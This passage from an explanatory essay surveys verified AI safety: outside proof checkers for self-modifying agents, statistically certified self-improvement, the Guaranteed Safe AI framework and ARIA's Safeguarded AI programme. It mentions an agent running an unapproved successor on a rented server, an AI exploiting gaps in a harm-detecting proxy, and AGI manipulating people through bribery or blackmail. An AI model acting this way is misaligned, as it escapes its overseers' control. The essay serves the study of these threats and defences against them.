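Another answer is that engineers can put a fixed checker outside the agent, so that no agent needs to endorse its own logic. The checker installs a new program only if someone supplies a proof in T that this particular program meets a fixed specification. If the first program meets the specification, and T proves nothing false about programs, every later program meets it too. People make this argument once, from outside the system, and T doesn't get weaker from one generation to the next.

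This approach works even for a successor that searches for its own proofs. The checker requires a proof that the successor's code never acts without a valid proof in T. This is an ordinary property of a program, like a message filter dropping unsigned commands. Requiring a proof that the successor's actions will be safe would bring back the obstacle, so people who trust T must conclude for themselves that the actions are safe.

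Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, applies this idea to programming languages that can change their own rules. A language model or a person proposes a change together with a proof, and only the small checker has to be trusted. In Amin's main example, a Lean proof must show that every program that already worked will still give the same result. The language normally can't use a number as a function, but one proposal makes (2 3 4) multiply the three numbers and return 24. The checker accepts this proposal because existing programs such as (+ 1 2) still return the same results. It rejects another proposal that would double every numerical result.

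The system can also change a checker's rules, but only if a second checker one level up approves. However many levels there are, the top one has to stay fixed or go unchecked.

An outside checker can even let a theory grow stronger from one generation to the next. In a companion program, described on Reservoir's *climber* page, a small theory T₀ gains a new axiom whenever Lean accepts a proof that the axiom is true. One such axiom is "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". The extended theory proves that T₀ is consistent, which T₀ can't do. This growth is limited by what Lean can prove.

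The page describes this as a single step in a very simple logic, and the step is easier than it sounds. T₀ can't prove its own consistency because it has no axioms about provability, not because of Gödel's theorem. The demonstration therefore shows that the checker works but doesn't test it against the Löbian obstacle.

The fixed checker is the most practical of these answers, and the shields and certificates of the last two sections already follow the same pattern. It has four main limits:

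- Someone has to find a concrete proof about each successor. For a small program, AI agents may be able to write one. For a large neural network, nobody can yet prove much, however good the logic is.
- The agent can't improve the checker beyond certain limits. It could install a faster checker with a proof that the new one accepts exactly the same proofs as the old. A checker with stronger axioms needs approval from outside.
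- The specification is fixed too, so an error in it passes to every generation until people correct it.
- The checker controls only the computers it guards. An agent that can rent a server elsewhere could run an unapproved successor there, unless the specification forbids this and the proof covers every way of doing it.

The Löbian obstacle therefore matters most for an unsupervised agent that has to judge new forms of reasoning for itself. If people keep control of the checker, finding a proof about each successor is the bigger problem.

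### Self-modification guided by tests

Recent systems that rewrite their own code avoid this difficulty by not requiring proof. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible way to build a Gödel machine before language-model agents, and the later systems inspired by the Gödel machine accept changes based on tests.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), a coding agent modifies its own code and adds promising versions to an archive. It can branch off from any archived version, so one disappointing change doesn't end the search. The agent can't modify the program that maintains the archive and picks which versions to modify next. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a version by its descendants as well. This is a rough substitute for the Gödel machine's comparison with all future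 rewrites. In two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, the agent can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications.

A higher test score carries no guarantee, because a worse version can do better by luck. The more versions an agent tries, the more often this happens. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance that the agent ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement. They start with an error budget δ, such as 5%, and allow attempt number k an error probability of

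αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)).

The first attempt gets 2.5%, the second about 0.8% and the tenth about 0.05%. The total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts there are. The agent can search for changes in any way it likes, but each finished candidate must beat the current version on newly drawn test cases.

In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical method. When it accepted any change that passed a brief test, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With the statistical certificate, none did, and the final score rose slightly, from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the certificate required about nine times as many evaluations. In a version of the task with a stricter accuracy requirement, the brief test let through no such changes either, so the certificate only added evaluations. A simpler rule that allowed every attempt a 5% error did just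 as well in both versions.

They also tested the system on an image classifier. A lower learning rate raised the classifier's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 fresh draws from a pool of test images, and the system adopted the new version. The next candidate had gained 0.4 points in development, but the gain disappeared on fresh draws, so the system rejected it. Two decisions are too few to show whether the error limit holds over a long run. In a revision of the paper, Wu and colleagues no longer count some earlier results as certified, because the published graphs don't support them.

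The error budget shrinks over time, much as the theories in the chain get weaker. By the paper's formula for one simple test, a candidate that is better by one percentage point needs about 370,000 test cases to have a 90% chance of acceptance on the tenth attempt, and about 500,000 on the hundredth. Wu and colleagues prove that if there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence available to each attempt can be, the expected number of accepted changes is finite, so the agent eventually stops improving.

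*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) relaxes the requirement so that the budget lasts longer. Its system, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad, meaning that they lower the average score by at least a chosen tolerance. TRUST measures the evidence with a betting account like the monitor's in the previous section, and accepts a change when the account reaches 1/α. If a 10% limit is split equally over ten rounds, α is 1% in the first round, so the account must reach 100. Each accepted change makes the next test easier. After four acceptances, α is 5% and the account only has to reach 20.

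TRUST improves an agent's prompts, memory, tools and workflows without changing the language model. In tests with two language models on three sets of question-answering and programming tasks, a system that accepted every change with a higher score made the agent worse with 45.6% of the changes it accepted, on average, compared with 2.8% for TRUST. An agent that sees its results on test cases may adapt to them, so TRUST's guarantee depends on designers choosing an upper limit for how much reusing those cases inflates later scores. If they set the limit too low, the theorem no longer applies.

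Small losses can also add up. With a tolerance of one percentage point, 20 accepted changes that each lowered the score by 0.9 points would lower it by 18 points in total, and none would count as bad. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research that describes this kind of gradual decline in medical prediction models. It didn't happen in the TRUST experiments, where the largest drop during a run averaged less than 0.05 points.

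Neither system lets the agent rewrite its own checker. Wu and colleagues explicitly protect the evaluator, the access to test data, the certificate program and the record of the error budget. Changing any of these requires a separate argument that the guarantee still holds. Statistical self-modification therefore also relies on a fixed outside checker, but one that requires much weaker evidence than a proof.

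The guarantees also concern average scores, and Wu and colleagues say theirs doesn't limit rare catastrophic losses. Suppose an update raises an agent's success rate from 77% to 79% but makes it delete the user's files once in 10,000 tasks. In 25,000 test cases, this would happen two or three times. Even if the evaluator counted each deletion as a failed task, the deletions would lower the average by only 0.01 percentage points, and the update would almost certainly pass.

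## Guaranteed Safe AI: proofs about effects on the world

The proofs in earlier sections are about machine code, a network's outputs or a simple physical quantity such as a car's distance to an obstacle. The 2015 argument also included the hope of guarantees about high-level properties. Since 2023 several researchers have proposed ways to prove what an AI system will and won't do to the world. They want theorems such as "this system won't help anyone release a virus", or at least a proven limit on the chance that it will.

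### The claim that proof is the only path

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest version of this proposal. They argue that only mathematical proof can guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They write that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible." As with the Signal code, people could also use proofs from an AI they don't trust.

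Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, powerful AI would run only as proof-carrying code, an idea that George Necula proposed in 1998. Each program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the hardware runs it only if the proof is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro extend this to physical devices. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. To prevent this, the design program would release only designs that it could prove safe for people, the DNA machine would need a proof before making anything, and the drones would need one before taking off.

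Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect these proofs to be about neural networks, which they consider too messy. Networks would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would translate those into ordinary code that is easier to verify. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which an automated tool analysed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need to reach the level of AGI before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, which might be too late. They hope that separate tools for analysing networks will get there sooner.

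Tegmark and Omohundro argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that proof is the only path to controllable AGI. Under the theorem, any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it.

This inference works only if the axioms describe the system completely. Suppose they give a car's braking deceleration only as between 3 and 5 m/s². Nobody can prove from them that the car will stop within 45 metres from a speed of 20 m/s, because at 3 m/s² it would need 67 metres. But the real car may always brake at 5 m/s² and stop in 40 metres. The lack of a proof therefore shows that the axioms are incomplete, but not whether the car is dangerous.

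For a fully described computer with a finite number of states, the inference is correct, because checking every state amounts to a proof. But the number of states doubles with every bit of memory, as the number of cases did with every ReLU, so the proof might be far too long to find. Tegmark and Omohundro argue more convincingly that without a proof, people's confidence in safety has to rest on evidence, which a clever adversary can fake.

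### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches. The 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2015 agenda. Their guarantees have three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
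- The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or limits the chance that it doesn't.

The world model is therefore a very detailed φ, and the specification is a ψ about outcomes instead of outputs. The water tank's shield is a small working example.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give if it worked, regardless of how hard it would be to build. The table lists some of the grades.

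| Part | Low grade | Middle grade | High grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to agree with the laws of physics |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: people judge the system by intuition | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: a complete statement of everything people might want |
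| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proven upper limit on the chance of failure |

The highest grade for world models is to have no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The highest grade for verifiers is a proof short enough for people to read. Strong guarantees need a verifier of at least grade 8, which runs a search of limited length and also measures how much the search left uncovered. One system can mix grades, for example by using an exact model of its electronics and a much rougher one of its users.

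By these grades, the first ACAS Xu proofs used a grade 3 specification and roughly a grade 9 verifier, but no model of the aircraft's motion.

### Blackouts on a small grid

A simple power grid shows how the parts work together. Suppose a town needs two generators by day and one at night. Each hour, a neural network selects how many to run, with the goal of saving fuel.

In the world model, each running generator breaks down in a given hour with probability q. The engineers don't know q exactly, but they are sure it is at most 1 in 1,000. Breakdowns are independent, and a replacement is ready by the next hour. The specification requires the chance of a blackout on any day to be at most 1 in 10,000.

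The verifier first proves that the network always runs at least one spare generator, whatever inputs it receives. During the day, a blackout then requires at least two of three generators to fail in the same hour, which has a probability of at most 3q². At night both of two have to fail, with a probability of q². Over 24 hours, the chance of a blackout is therefore at most

24 × 3q² = 72q² ≤ 0.000072,

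or about 1 in 14,000, so the system meets the specification. Without a spare, a single daytime hour would carry a risk of about 1 in 500.

The verifier can also check the network's outputs without analysing the network itself. If the network produces a plan for each day, a short program can check that all 24 numbers include a spare, and reject the plan otherwise. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework allows this kind of check, so the AI itself can be as complicated as its developers like.

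The engineers gave no probabilities for the different values of q, so the proof has to hold for all of them. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. With Bayesian uncertainty, people assign a probability to each possibility. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition covers both, because the world model gives a set of probability distributions for every state and action, and the guarantee has to hold for each one.

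Knightian uncertainty can weaken a guarantee a lot. Suppose the generators share a fuel supply, so the engineers can't rule out that they fail together. If the model allows any connection between breakdowns, the generators might always fail in pairs, and the chance of losing two in one hour could be as high as 1.5q. The limit on that chance for a whole day rises to 36q, or 3.6%, which is 500 times higher than before.

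Now suppose the engineers are 99% sure that breakdowns are independent. The limit becomes

0.99 × 0.000072 + 0.01 × 0.036 ≈ 0.00043,

or about 1 in 2,300. A doubt of only 1% is enough to break the specification. The engineers could then install separate fuel tanks, which would probably improve the town's safety more than a better proof.

### When the world model is wrong

The model may also be wrong in a way that nobody thought to include. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, then it does so in the real world with a probability of at least

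(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With hourly steps and an ε of 1 in 100,000, this is about 92% for a year, even if the proof allows no failures. To keep the risk from model errors below 1 in 10,000 a year, ε would have to be about 1 in 90 million. By the 3/n rule for testing, confirming such a small ε from observation alone would take about 30,000 years without an error. Engineers who use a world model therefore still have the problem of measuring rare failures, because they have to show that the model is rarely wrong, using physics, experience and judgement as well as data.

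Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that engineers monitor the system for signs that the model is inaccurate, and keep a backup controller ready to bring the system to a safe state. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time. The formula gives 99.98% for one day, but 365 daily approvals give the same 92% for the year unless the engineers learn something between approvals that lets them catch a faulty model.

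### What "do not harm people" would mean

Harm is harder to define than a blackout. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a definition based on causes. The model assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and sets a default utility, which represents what a person could normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default when another action would have led to a better one.

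Suppose a medical AI prescribes a drug that leaves a patient at 0.5, when another drug would have led to 0.9. The AI has harmed the patient if the default is 0.8, the usual level for healthy people, but not if it is 0.3, the usual level for untreated patients. Whether the AI has done harm therefore depends on the default, which the proof takes as given. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point, and admit that applying it in a complex world model would be a serious challenge.

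Dalrymple's first thesis for Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, avoids a default utility by comparing the AI with one that does nothing. In words, its example of a specification is

Pr[the AI's actions harm someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing] < 10⁻⁴.

An AI that never acts meets this requirement, but one that reorganises a country's ambulances almost certainly fails it, even if it saves a thousand lives a year, because an ambulance will arrive too late for some patient whom the old system would have saved. The requirement is too lenient for an AI driving a car at speed. The car would crash if the AI did nothing, so a crash that the AI caused wouldn't count against it.

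Developers could specify something easier to measure than harm, such as the number of emergency hospital admissions. But an AI could reduce that number by making hospitals harder to reach. Developers could also train a network to recognise harm and use it in the specification, but the AI would then have an incentive to look for harmful outcomes that the network misses. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can work well in normal situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it.

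Even a perfect definition would not solve the problem of the world model. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller is safe to take. The effect of the answer depends on the person's weight, liver and other medicines, and on whether they are asking for themselves.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to model human behaviour in a way that is both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest listing the ways people might behave, without probabilities, and proving the system safe for each. Suppose someone asks the system what dose of a drug to take. If the list includes everything people might do, it includes misreading the correct dose and taking ten times as much, so no answer is provably safe. Refusing to answer isn't safe either, because the person may guess. If the list includes only sensible behaviour, the guarantee doesn't cover anyone who behaves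 differently. The designers of a shield for road traffic faced the same choice.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts about specifications by pointing out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should aim for. They add that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For instance, an engineer can define a collision but not every image of a pedestrian. AI could also help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two candidates conflict.

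These replies work well for cars, but a chatbot's advice has no equivalent of a collision. One advantage of a written specification is that outsiders can read it and object. The town's residents could say that one blackout in 10,000 days is too many, but they couldn't easily find out what level of risk an ordinary trained network allows.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA has tried to put this framework into practice through its Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million according to the programme page. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, published its original thesis in February 2024.

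He proposed a "gatekeeper" that would stand between a powerful AI and the world. AI models would help scientists write world models and specifications, and people would audit every change. Other models would search for proofs and train a controller that is easy to verify. The controller could go into use only after a verified checker had accepted the proof. The programme had three work areas, each meant to answer a sceptical claim:

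- Scaffolding would answer the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. Researchers would build a modelling language and a proof checker, with tools for experts who aren't mathematicians.
- Machine learning would answer the claim that provably safe systems can't compete. Researchers would train a controller that has proven safety limits and still outperforms unverified ones in simulation.
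- Applications would answer the claim that nobody would use such systems. An organisation would run one in practice, perhaps to balance an electricity grid or plan clinical trials.

ARIA (2024) opened the first call for proposals, worth £3.5 million, for part of the scaffolding work.

Dalrymple's larger aim was for governments and companies to agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers until the world had defences against AI systems that escape human control. In his simplified game-theory model, such an agreement could be stable if the defences took less than 15 years to develop and the gatekept systems earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would.

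In November 2025 the programme changed direction. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the skills the machine-learning teams were meant to create. Applications were about to close, and he thought ARIA would probably choose no team for the next phase, so it cancelled the work area. He wanted to extend the tools to software and hardware, and to demonstrate them on a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires.

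The new director, Nora Ammann, wrote the second version of the thesis, dated May 2026. She writes that £18 million meant for machine learning went to the tools instead. Another reason she gives for the change is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The programme now has two work areas, tooling and applications. Tooling includes a common mathematical language for different kinds of model, a database that accepts a statement only with a valid proof, ways for a few people to supervise many AI agents, and research on who should decide which risks are acceptable. In May 2026 the tooling work was fully funded, some money for applications was still available, and the programme was due to end in late 2027.

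The plan still includes physical systems. ARIA says researchers on one project, SAILS, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. Ammann thinks a conventional proof of stability may not be feasible for a neural network that controls a power grid, and suggests learned certificates like those for the pendulum and the vehicle. For climate science and epidemiology, she suggests that researchers may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness.

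The new direction is not evidence that world models have failed, because Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning work for a different reason. But the programme's first practical target is now software, where proofs had already succeeded. Neither the thesis nor the interview reports a verified controller running a real grid. Ammann also lists trust in AI as an open question. The approach doesn't require blind trust in AI agents, but how much the agents can help still depends on how reliable and steerable they are.

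### Models of cells and societies

Critics argue that nobody can build an adequate model of the systems that matter most. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include a DNA machine that accepts a sequence only if the risk of harmful uses is provably below a limit. The speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that scientists don't know the function of about 40% of human RNA. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one of the simplest known cells. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, all much more complicated. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can tell from the laws of physics alone whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

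They have three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This is true of uncertainty the modellers recognise, but the grid example shows how quickly such a guarantee becomes useless.

They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, in which case accurate models of the world must be possible. But an attacker can find one plan that works without having a model good enough to prove that every plan is safe. Similarly, a chemist can know that one substance is poisonous without being able to predict the effect of every other molecule. An AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't audit.

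Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to prove a system safe, then presumably nobody can ensure its safety by other means. This is probably true if ensuring safety means guaranteeing it. Critics can accept that and still prefer tests, monitoring and gradual deployment, which reduce risk without guaranteeing safety.

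### Proofs about a particular machine

Another objection is that a proof applies to a design, while people use a particular machine. A buyer would have to check that every wire and transistor of a DNA machine matches the verified design, and that nobody has added a back door. Someone who talks to a chatbot over the internet can't even see the computer. Verified software can also fail because of the physics of its hardware. In some memory chips, a program that repeatedly reads one row of memory can change bits in the next row, even if it isn't allowed to write there.

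Tegmark and Omohundro want to answer this with hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, so that other machines stop accepting its signatures. Simple versions exist, but the two researchers list a formal proof that a device can detect every physically possible attack as an open problem. Ammann accepts that the objection matters, writing that people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to believe it is about the system in front of them. She has made this one of the programme's research questions.

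Supporters also compare AI with bridges, which engineers design using mathematical models. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of models, but not a claim of certainty. Engineers also add safety margins and inspect bridges regularly, and bridges don't normally face an adversary searching for their weak points, as safeguards on a powerful AI might.

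### Rice's theorem

Some critics argue that proofs of AI safety are mathematically impossible. They cite Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever open a floodgate. Take any program P that has no access to the floodgate, and write a program Q that runs P and then opens the gate. Q opens the gate exactly when P finishes. The checker could therefore always tell whether P finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

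But engineers don't need a checker that gives the right answer for every program. A checker that requires a proof with each program will reject some safe ones, including Q when P runs forever but nobody can prove that it does. The engineer can then write a program that is easier to prove safe, such as one that opens the gate only when a sensor shows the river is low. The seL4 kernel and Signal's library have proofs even though Rice's theorem applies to programs in general.

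The theorem therefore doesn't rule out Guaranteed Safe AI, but because of it, developers have to design systems so that they can be proved safe. In practice, it matters how many useful systems they would have to give up, since the checker rejects even a safe large network if nobody can find a proof. Checking individual plans avoids this problem for generators, because a plan is just 24 numbers. It doesn't work for a conversation, because nobody can state the rule to check.

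### Competition from unverified systems

Companies may also ignore verified AI if unverified AI is cheaper or more capable. *Formal Verification is Overrated* calls the approach uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that much of the cost is paid only once. Suppose a world model and specification cost £50 million, and each new system then costs £1 million to verify. If thorough testing costs £3 million per system, verification is cheaper overall after 25 systems. Recent proofs by AI agents, such as those for cryptographic code, were cheap, which makes the £1 million more plausible. They have less effect on the £50 million, and the model also needs regular updates as the world changes.

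This reply concerns the effort of checking and doesn't help if the verified system can do less than an unverified one. Tegmark and Omohundro think ordinary code could match a neural network's performance once someone has extracted the network's algorithm. Nobody has shown this for a large language model, and adding numbers is much simpler than answering a medical question.

They would therefore also change the law. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that AGI without at least quantitative safety limits should be illegal, just as companies can't sell a drug without evidence of its safety. But regulators approve drugs based on clinical trials, so the comparison supports statistical limits better than it supports proof. The plan for hardware that runs only proof-carrying code would also need every major chip maker to take part, and it wouldn't affect the chips people already own.

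### Where critics and supporters agree

The two sides disagree less than the title phrase "the only path" suggests. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* is "broadly a fan" of using AI to build verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with problems that are easy to specify, such as proving that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues want a mixture of methods, including ordinary tests, and expect partial successes to be useful even if their most ambitious proposals fail.

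Their examples of partial successes include AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time, and DNA machines that can't make certain known pathogens. A DNA machine can meet that requirement by comparing each order with a list, and engineers can prove, without a model of the human body, that it always does so. But the guarantee doesn't cover dangerous sequences that aren't on the list, and this gap matters more if an AI can design new ones.

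Narrow guarantees of this kind could still protect people from an unverified AI by limiting what it can reach. A provably secure login would stop the AI from breaking in, but not from persuading an employee to log in on its behalf. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AGI to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery and blackmail. They would therefore have secure hardware, rather than small groups of people, control the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. The hardware would enforce precise rules, which someone would still have to write correctly.
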